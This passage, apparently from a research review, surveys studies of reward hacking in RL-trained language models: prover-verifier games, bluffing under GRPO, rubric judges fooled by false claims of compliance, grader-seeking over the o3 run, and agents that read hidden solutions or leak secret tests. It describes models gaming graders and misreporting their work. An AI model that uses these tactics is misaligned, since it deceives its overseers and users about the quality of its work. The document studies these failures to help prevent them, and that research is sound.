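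The rubrics' weighting may explain why. About 90% of the weight was on criteria that rewarded a response for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting, and less than 9% was on criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers became much longer and contained more false claims. Under these rubrics, adding a relevant-sounding claim can earn credit for another criterion, and the response loses almost no credit if the claim is wrong.

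This explanation rests on correlations, and the researchers didn't test it by changing the weights. They also trained each version only once, and their panel consists of models that may share blind spots with the judges. Still, the strong judge clearly helped. With it, overall quality fell less than half as much as with the weak judge in medicine, and less than a fifth as much in science.

### Training the judge to resist

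The judges in the previous experiments stayed the same while the models learned. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, then at OpenAI, instead trained the judge against models trying to fool it. They used grade-school math problems with known answers. One model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a smaller model, the verifier, scored how convincing they were.

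The researchers wanted two properties. The prover should give right solutions that the verifier accepts, and no prover of the same kind should be able to get a wrong solution accepted. They proved that an idealised version of the game has a stable outcome exactly when both properties hold. In that version, the verifier commits to its way of judging, and the prover then responds as well as it can. Real models don't meet the proof's assumptions, so the team looked for an approximation by repeating two steps:

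1. Train the verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using solutions from the provers of all earlier rounds.
2. Train the prover with RL in two roles. In the helpful role, it earns reward for solutions that are right and convincing, and in the sneaky role for solutions that are wrong and convincing.

After each round, the team trained new provers to attack the verifier and counted the training steps they needed to find an exploit. Two kinds of attacker were rewarded for solutions that were both wrong and convincing, with a different balance between the two aims. They counted as successful when at least 95% of their solutions were wrong and the verifier scored those as highly as correct ones. A third kind was rewarded only for being convincing, as in ordinary training on approval, and counted as successful when its accuracy fell below 20%.

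Over five rounds, all three kinds of attacker needed more and more training steps to find an exploit. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier built with a hundredth of the prover's computing power. Against a smaller verifier, built with a thousandth, two of the three kinds still found exploits until the fourth round. Wrong solutions that would convince the verifier might still have existed, but the attackers could no longer find them with this much training.

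Making the verifier bigger didn't always help. When it was as large as the prover, the main training method did not make it more robust from round to round. The team suspected that a sneaky prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though they couldn't rule out poorly chosen training settings. If they are right, how hard a judge is to model depends on how much the model resembles it as well as on how much work the judge does. Training became unstable when the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, perhaps because it was too weak to check the solutions at all.

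The choice of reward also mattered. When the team's reward emphasized the prover's role more than convincing the verifier, the number of steps a sneaky prover needed fell between the first and third rounds, then rose again. The team suspected that the two provers had adopted different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without learning to check the mathematics.

Training made the verifier harder to fool, but the wrong solutions that still fooled it became subtler. Early ones contained several obvious errors, while later ones might contain a single mistake in turning a sentence into an equation. People given 45 seconds per solution also became worse at identifying these solutions as wrong, although this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

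The same people found the helpful prover's correct solutions easier to judge in later rounds. When the team rewarded a prover only for correct answers, that prover became more accurate than the helpful one, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. Judges with little time then struggled to recognise good work. A model may therefore have to put some effort into making right answers easy to accept, as well as getting them right.

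Training the verifier requires an answer key, so this method doesn't directly apply to the 300-page report or to a research plan. The team tested it on only one set of fairly easy problems, and stronger attacks might have succeeded where theirs failed.

### Was the accepted wrong output cheap to find?

| Experiment | Wrong outputs that passed | Evidence about effort | Cheap to find? |
|---|---|---|---|
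| Wen and colleagues, reading | Persuasive arguments for wrong answers | The model couldn't see enough of most stories to answer correctly | Yes, but mostly because the honest route was closed |
| Wen and colleagues, programming | Programs that handled only simple cases | Passing two easy tests is never harder than passing them all | Probably, though nobody measured it |
| Wang and colleagues, planted shortcuts | Copied answers, minus signs, a stray keyword | Models could earn the reward early in their reasoning | Yes, by design |
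| Mahmoud and colleagues, weak judge | Answers that half-satisfied the rubric | The same few kinds of mistake throughout training | Probably |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, strong judge | Long answers that included more claims, some of them false | Few penalties for added errors | Probably, because of the rubric more than the judge |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Solutions with subtle mistakes | Training steps needed to find an exploit | Cheaper at first, then increasingly expensive |

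A trick can take much more effort to find during training than to use on each new task. In Wang and colleagues' test with arithmetic in the hints, models took longer to learn to use the harder hints, but once a model had learned, it could do so on every problem with a hint. The attackers in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment had to train for longer each round, but could then produce convincing wrong solutions on demand. Training the judge mainly raises the one-off effort of learning how it judges (K in the earlier formula), which matters little over enough tasks, unless training ends before the model finds the trick.

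The rubric study suggests that training needn't involve much searching for answers that a weak judge wrongly passes. Even at the first checkpoint, the whole panel rejected many of the weak judge's new credits. The model was already producing partial answers of this kind, and RL only had to make them more common.

None of these experiments compared, in the same units, the effort of producing a fake that researchers hadn't planted with the effort of doing the same task well. Chandna and colleagues came closest when they repeated the reading experiment, giving the model a workable way to do the task honestly and a judge that could tell when it did. The training reward then rose along with accuracy. But they also changed the underlying model and didn't ask people to judge its answers.

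## Whether models learn to win approval before they learn the task

RL strengthens only behavior that a model already produces at least sometimes, so what the model learns first depends on what it tries early in training and how often each kind of attempt is rewarded.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a model can either attempt a task honestly or bluff, meaning that it skips the work and gives an answer that may pass anyway. An honest attempt succeeds with chance *p*, a bluff passes with chance *q*, and either earns one point. If p = 0.2, q = 0.4 and the model does each half the time, its average reward is 0.3. Bluffs score 0.1 above that average and honest attempts 0.1 below it, so training makes bluffs more common. If p is 0.5 instead, the average is 0.45 and honest attempts score above it, so training makes them more common.

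Honest attempts also give the model practice. Suppose that each round of training changes how often the model gives each kind of answer in proportion to the reward that kind received, and that p rises by 0.04 times the share of attempts. If p starts at 0.2, attempts make up only 1.5% of answers after eight rounds, and p stalls near 0.26 because the model has almost stopped practising. If p starts at 0.35, the model also shifts towards bluffing at first, but p passes 0.4 in the third round, when attempts still make up 44% of answers, and attempts then become more common again. The average reward rises in both cases, so it isn't enough to tell them apart.

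### A verdict that no test can confirm

Bottman and Oblomkov studied a real version of this competition, in which models judged whether Python functions were correct. Half of the functions were working solutions to short programming problems, and the other half were copies with one small change that made them fail at least one hidden test. In one example, the function should return a given term of an arithmetic progression, but the altered copy subtracts 2 where it should subtract 1. For a progression that starts at 1 and goes up in twos, it gives the fifth term as 7 instead of 9.

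A model could answer CORRECT, which no test can confirm, or BUGGY with an input on which the function fails. A program checked that input by running the original and altered functions on it and comparing the results. A correct function has no valid failing input. The reward was *b* for CORRECT, *r* for BUGGY with a valid failing input, and zero for BUGGY with an invalid one.

The bluff always passes, so the experiment tests what training does when approval is as easy as possible to win but the task still takes some ability.

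Most of the runs used logic puzzles as a controlled substitute for code. Each puzzle gives some facts and rules and asks whether a goal follows from them. A proof shows that the goal follows, and a complete list of everything that follows shows that it doesn't if the goal is missing from the list. A checker can therefore confirm either answer, but the researchers gave a reward of b for "it follows" even without a valid proof, so that this answer served the same role as CORRECT.

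When the models were instead rewarded only for answers with valid evidence, they stayed honest throughout training, saying that the goal didn't follow on 90–99.5% of the puzzles where it was unreachable. This remedy isn't available for code, because an answer of CORRECT comes with no evidence to check.

### When the bluff pays better

The researchers trained their models with GRPO, an RL method that draws several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose k of the n answers to a buggy function are bluffs and the rest are attempts that succeed with chance p. The average reward is then (kb + (n − k)pr)/n, and on average the two kinds of answer differ from it by

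bluff: (n − k)/n · (b − pr)

attempt: k/n · (pr − b).

Whatever the mixture, training favours the attempt if pr is greater than b and the bluff if it is smaller. The baseline prediction is therefore that honesty survives when

pr/b > 1.

The coding model's attempts succeeded 73.5% of the time before RL, so r would have to be more than 1.36 times b. In the earlier illustration, r and b were equal and the bluff passed only some of the time, so the condition was p > q.

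The same comparison appears in a rule that the engineer C. K. Chow published in 1970 for classifiers that can decline to answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses λ points. Answering has the higher expected score if p − (1 − p)λ > 0, or λ < p/(1 − p). Adding λ to every score gives the same inequality as before, with b = λ for "I don't know" and r = 1 + λ for a right answer. Here the guaranteed score comes from declining to answer, whereas in Bottman and Oblomkov's case it comes from bluffing. If λ is zero, guessing has the higher expected score whenever it has any chance of being right, as Kalai and colleagues pointed out about graders that give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

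They tested Chow's version on school mathematics problems with a model that was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, which puts the threshold at λ = 2.34. After training with a penalty a quarter of that size, the model declined to answer only 1–3% of new problems. After training with a penalty four times the threshold, it declined at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

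### Two classes that share an answer

The baseline leaves out the correct functions, for which CORRECT is the right answer. Every update that teaches the model to answer CORRECT on those functions also pushes it towards CORRECT on buggy ones. The fuller condition for an update to make the model more honest is

p̃r/b > 1 + κ.

Here p̃ is the success rate averaged over buggy functions, with more weight on those for which the model still gives both answers. The other new term, κ, is the pull from the correct functions:

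κ = s · (W_o c)/(W_t b).

W_t is the sum of h(1 − h) over the buggy functions, where h is the probability that the model answers BUGGY. W_o is the same sum over the correct functions. A function adds 0.25 to its sum when the model is equally likely to give either answer, and nothing when the model always gives the same answer. On correct functions, c is how much more reward the right answer gets than the wrong one, and s measures how strongly an update on a correct function changes the answer on a buggy one. The derivation covers only one small update at a time and uses an average for the influence of each function on each other function, so it predicts the direction of a step rather than the result of a whole run.

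The researchers measured s from the models' gradients, the directions in which training would change their weights. In the logic-puzzle model they measured, s was close to 1, so an update to the answer on one kind of puzzle changed the answer on the other kind almost as much. On code, the extra term raised the threshold for pr/b from 1 to about 2.1 at the start of training.

As the model becomes confident in its answers on correct functions, W_o shrinks and κ falls towards zero. A run with pr/b between 1 and 1 + κ should therefore move towards bluffing at first and then back. The table shows this pattern for the coding model.

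| pr/b | Buggy functions called BUGGY | Correct functions called CORRECT |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 66% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39%, after falling to 0% | 97% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% |

These results are after 100 training steps. The bottom row shows that rewarding honesty too heavily also leads the model to call more than half of the correct functions buggy. Another small model, Phi-3.5-mini, behaved similarly, calling only 52% of the correct functions correct at the highest ratio.

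The researchers also trained the coding model on buggy functions alone, at the ratio where it had first fallen to zero. The early fall disappeared, and after ten steps the model called 92% of buggy functions buggy. But by step 30 it also called every correct function buggy, the same kind of failure in the opposite direction, because it had learned which answer was rewarded.

### Why a good checker makes honesty a race

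The success rate p also changes during training. A checker rewards only attempts that succeed, so training with one improves the model's attempts. If the model starts just below the threshold, bluffs increasingly replace attempts while the remaining attempts improve, and the outcome depends on which happens faster.

To test this, Bottman and Oblomkov needed a reward that had the same average value at the start but gave the model no reason to improve. They used a *lottery*, which gave an honest verdict a reward of r with probability equal to the starting model's success rate, whether or not the evidence was valid. In every matched pair of runs they compared, the share of valid attempts rose under the checker, but under the lottery it stayed near the starting rate for as long as the model kept making attempts.

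The table shows how honest the main logic-puzzle model was at the end of training. It started almost fully honest, and its evidence was valid 77% of the time.

| pr/b at the start | Honesty with the checker | Honesty with the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0% in all three runs | 0% |
| 0.93 | 76% and 35% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 68–85% in four runs | 0–1% in four runs |
| 1.07 | 94% and 96% | 87% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% |

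At 0.95, honesty in the four checked runs fell as low as 6–48% before recovering. Their success rate had meanwhile risen from 77% to 86–87%, which lifted pr/b above 1. The researchers attribute about 11 points of the 12-point improvement in the model's attempts to better work, and only about one to the model no longer attempting puzzles it found hard.

In all seven combinations of task and model, no run that started above 1 collapsed (ended with honesty of 20% or less). Nine matched pairs of runs started below 1. Of the nine checked runs, five ended at least 60% honest, two ended between 20% and 60%, and two collapsed. All nine lottery runs collapsed.

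A stronger test of the theory came from harder puzzles, on which the model's success rate started at 66%. The researchers used runs at other payoffs to fit a model of the race, then recorded its predictions before running three new seeds at pr/b = 0.92. The fitted model gave each checked run a 4–13% chance of recovering within 160 steps and predicted that every lottery run would collapse. None of the checked runs recovered, though they ended 20–47% honest, while the lottery runs ended 0–0.2% honest. Near the threshold, two runs that differed only in the order of their training data could end very differently, and the outcome wasn't clear from their first 30 steps.

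The collapsed models could still tell the puzzles apart. Before RL, the researchers fitted a probe to the model's internal values to detect whether a goal followed from the facts. In ten collapsed models, the same probe still ranked a random pair of puzzles correctly 92–99% of the time. The models gave the rewarded answer while their internal values still carried the right one, so training had changed their answers more than their ability to solve the puzzles.

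The models had only 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and the runs lasted at most 200 steps. The coding results place the threshold only somewhere between 0.95 and 2, and each coding run used one seed. An unverified answer also earned the same reward every time, whereas most judges catch some bluffs. The experiment shows that, under conditions unusually favourable to bluffing, a model can come to rely on bluffing before it gets good enough at the task to earn as much by doing it.

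### Building competence first

If a model's honesty depends on whether it learns the task before it learns to bluff, a developer can train it on the task first and only then expose it to a reward that favours bluffing. Bottman and Oblomkov first trained the model for the harder puzzles with a reward given only for valid evidence, which raised its success rate from 66% to 77%. They then switched to the payoffs under which the original model's honesty had fallen to 4–15%. In three runs, the prepared model's honesty never fell below 67% and ended at 78–82%.

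The higher success rate raised pr/b from 0.92 to 1.07 with the payoffs unchanged. The first phase had also made the model surer about puzzles whose goal does follow, which reduced the early pull towards bluffing. The result suggests that early competence can protect a model from approval-seeking, as long as honest work then earns more reward than bluffing.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, prepared models for RL with a less clear-cut reward, in which a judge marks open-ended answers against a rubric. They compared two ways of doing this, both using a larger teacher model that could see the rubric. In the first, the student learned to imitate complete answers the teacher had written. In the second, called on-policy distillation, the student wrote its own answers and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word or part of a word. Both students then went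 through RL, with Qwen3-32B as the judge.

On a set of science questions, the student that had imitated whole answers increasingly claimed to have satisfied the rubric when it had not. When asked to derive a formula in statistical physics, it described the steps a derivation would take, then claimed that its answer was at least 7,000 words long and that it met the criteria. The judge gave it full marks. The other student wrote out actual formulas for the same question and scored 0.648.

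A search for phrases that claimed correctness or compliance flagged 75.2% of the imitating student's answers after 600 steps of RL, compared with 1.7% of the other student's. The researchers then told the same judge to mark the flagged answers again, give no credit for such claims alone, and quote the text that satisfied each content criterion. The imitating student's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the other student's fell from 0.894 to 0.889.

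These false passes were evidently easy to get, because a model can claim compliance in one sentence but needs the relevant knowledge to write a derivation. Once they were common, the reward also stopped distinguishing good answers from empty ones. In 41.2% of the groups of eight answers that the imitating student wrote to the same prompt, the judge gave every answer full marks. GRPO then has no above-average answer to reinforce, unless another part of the reward, such as a length penalty, separates the answers.

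The comparison doesn't show that greater competence prevented the bluffing. Before any RL, the smallest student scored about the same on medical questions whether it was prepared by imitation or distillation. On the science questions, a stricter judge scored it 0.606 after imitation and 0.642 after distillation, a small gap compared with the difference between 75.2% and 1.7%. The researchers suspect that the bluffing came from the teacher's answers. They had told the teacher to maximise its rubric score without mentioning the rubric, but its answers may still have contained claims that the student copied and RL then amplified.

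The student that had imitated complete answers found another bluff after the instruction to maximise the score was removed. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it wrote notes telling the reader to give a numerical example and discuss performance, but did neither, and earned 30 points out of 30. A rule for spotting such outlines flagged 42.6% of its answers late in training. The rule can also flag legitimate advice, but stricter marking still cut the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. The instruction therefore can't be the whole explanation. In the earlier illustration's terms, the two students may have differed less in p than in how often they bluffed when RL began.

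### When a model starts to follow its grader

A model can bluff by writing CORRECT, or claim to meet a rubric, out of habit. Højmark and colleagues looked for reward-seeking instead, and tracked it over the o3 training run. Besides the promise-breaking test, they used programming style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks and two ways of building a list.

The researchers couldn't simply state the grader's preference in the prompt. Models sometimes recognised this as a test, and in one transcript a model sided with users because it reasoned that graders would reward it for doing so. The researchers instead put the preferences into invented documents, with about 4,600 news articles, memos, papers and other texts for each. The documents described what each party wanted but not how AI systems responded, so a model couldn't just copy the behaviour of models in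 them.

Teaching a model a single preference also gave misleading results. In an early trial, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European law favored a certain way of writing lists. The model inferred that the leadership must support the law, so it adopted the style. A model that starts writing code in the grader's preferred style may likewise be predicting what users want. In the final method, the grader's preference therefore always conflicts with someone else's.

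Let f be one style and G and D the grader and the opposing party, such as users or the developer. One copy of the model learns that G prefers f and D prefers the alternative, and the other copy learns the reverse. The *grader gap* is

rate of f in the first copy − rate of f in the second copy.

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

Rates near 0% or 100% have little room to move, so the main comparisons use log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An eight-point rise from 90% to 98% is 1.7 on this scale, while an eight-point rise from 46% to 54% is 0.3. On the promise-breaking test, the gap is 16 points at the early checkpoint, or 0.75 in log-odds, and 78 points at the late one, or 4.2.

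Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favour trended upwards over the o3 run, though the size of the trend varied between evaluations. The gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, stayed flat or changed comparatively little. Those gaps should have grown too if the documents had merely made models more obedient to any authority they described. The honesty result also appeared in a second test, in which a model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

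To test the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different party (the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership). On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. They also compared two models trained by Redwood Research, the gpt-oss-120b version that had learned to exploit its scoring and a similar model based on Kimi K2.5. The training had raised the gap much less in the Kimi model. This matched Redwood's assessment of how thoroughly each model had learned to cheat.

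The early checkpoint complicates the promise-breaking results, because both sets of documents cut the rate of broken promises well below its starting level, whichever party they described as preferring honesty. The researchers suspect that so many documents about honesty made the model generally more honest. At the late checkpoint, documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing the task barely changed the rate, and only the opposite documents reduced it. Without the documents, the late checkpoint therefore behaved much like a model that assumes its grader rewards completion.

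The study is only indirect evidence about the order of learning, because it doesn't report how well each checkpoint did its tasks. Sensitivity to the grader was modest early in the run and strong late, which doesn't fit well with the idea that a model learns to win approval before it learns the task. But the model had already learned a lot about programming before RL began, and it may have learned simpler ways to win approval earlier. Both early and late checkpoints sometimes opened the grading script, in up to a third of samples on some tests.

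Evidence about another developer's models fits the same trend. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 represented easily exploited training tasks differently from others, and that the difference grew during training. Suppressing the model's internal representation of a grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward, so the representation had apparently helped it earn reward.

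The researchers limit their claims to the coding tasks they tested. They can't rule out that some difference between the two sets of documents favoured one party, and in some test settings the models seldom recalled what the documents had taught them.

### Harder tasks

Harder tasks lower p, so the simple comparison predicts more bluffing on them. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* with text versions of Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and the sliding 15-puzzle. In each game, the model could access a simulated file system where the researchers had hidden the solution and a buggy copy of the game's code. A program recorded whenever a model read the solution or used the bug, so nobody had to judge what counted as cheating.

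The researchers made the games harder by allowing fewer guesses, adding disks or shuffling the tiles more. For most combinations of five models and three games, the rate of cheating rose steadily over five levels of difficulty, although each combination had only ten games per level. Explicitly forbidding cheating reduced it in every model but did not eliminate it.

In a separate Wordle test, three of the models played series of ten games with a memory of the earlier games in the series. They often took several games to discover the hidden solution, but once a model had used it, it almost always used it again. The models weren't being trained, so they learned this only within a conversation, but the trick was still harder to find than to repeat.

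*SpecBench* (2026), a test of coding agents on long projects, provides similar evidence. It measures reward hacking as a gap in percentage points. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the number of lines in the reference solution. It never exceeded 21 points on programs of under 10,000 lines, but it reached 100 on some of more than 25,000. Length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). *SpecBench* attributes the growth mainly to the number of parts that have to work together, rather than to the difficulty of any single part.

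*Countdown-Code* (2026) found the opposite. It trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on a task that allowed cheating, then tested them on programming problems of two difficulties. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated was lower on the harder set for every model, reaching at most 14%. The researchers suggest that cheating was also harder on those problems. Difficulty can therefore lower q as well as p, and whether it favors cheating depends on which falls further. In Roth and colleagues' games, q hardly changed, because opening the hidden file took the same effort whether the puzzle was easy or hard.

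### Better models

More capable models should bluff less on a task if they can do it honestly more often. *SpecBench* found smaller gaps in models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, though the gaps did not disappear. *EvilGenie* (2025), which gave coding agents problems they could cheat on, reports that cheating fell with capability among Anthropic's reasoning models. But OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 cheated more than other models on problems with ambiguous instructions. The main comparison had only nine of these problems, along with 145 clear ones.

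Roth and colleagues found no simple relationship between skill and cheating across 12 models and 21 games. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-Codex won almost the same share of the games in which they didn't cheat, 52.3% and 52.6%, but cheated in 8.5% and 23.3% of their series. Gemma 4, which had the lowest win rate in honest games, 39.6%, cheated in 9.0%. These win rates are an imperfect measure of skill, because a model that cheats mainly on hard games is scored mostly on easy ones. Still, differences in how developers train their models seem to affect cheating more than differences in skill do.

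On the other side, Højmark and colleagues cite METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's secret tests, and METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Finding an exploit like that takes skill, so greater capability can raise q too. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest the same for unintentional mistakes, since their checkers accepted a far larger share of a stronger model's wrong answers than of a weaker model's.

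The evidence on both sides could be right if improving a model only changes how hard a task must be before bluffing works more often than attempting it. Suppose a model succeeds at 90% of easy tasks, 50% of medium ones and 10% of hard ones, and a bluff passes 30% of the time. Bluffing works better only on the hard tasks. If the model's successor succeeds at 95%, 80% and 35%, bluffing no longer works better on any of them, and the problem would seem to have gone away in a test made up of these tasks. It would return if the successor's bluffs passed 40% of the time, or if developers gave the successor harder tasks.

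*EvilGenie* found falling rates of cheating but says it can't rule out that cheating has moved to harder tasks. A fixed set of problems can't detect such a shift, because its problems become easier for models as they improve. Greenblatt's forecasts avoid this by holding a task's difficulty constant relative to the model attempting it.
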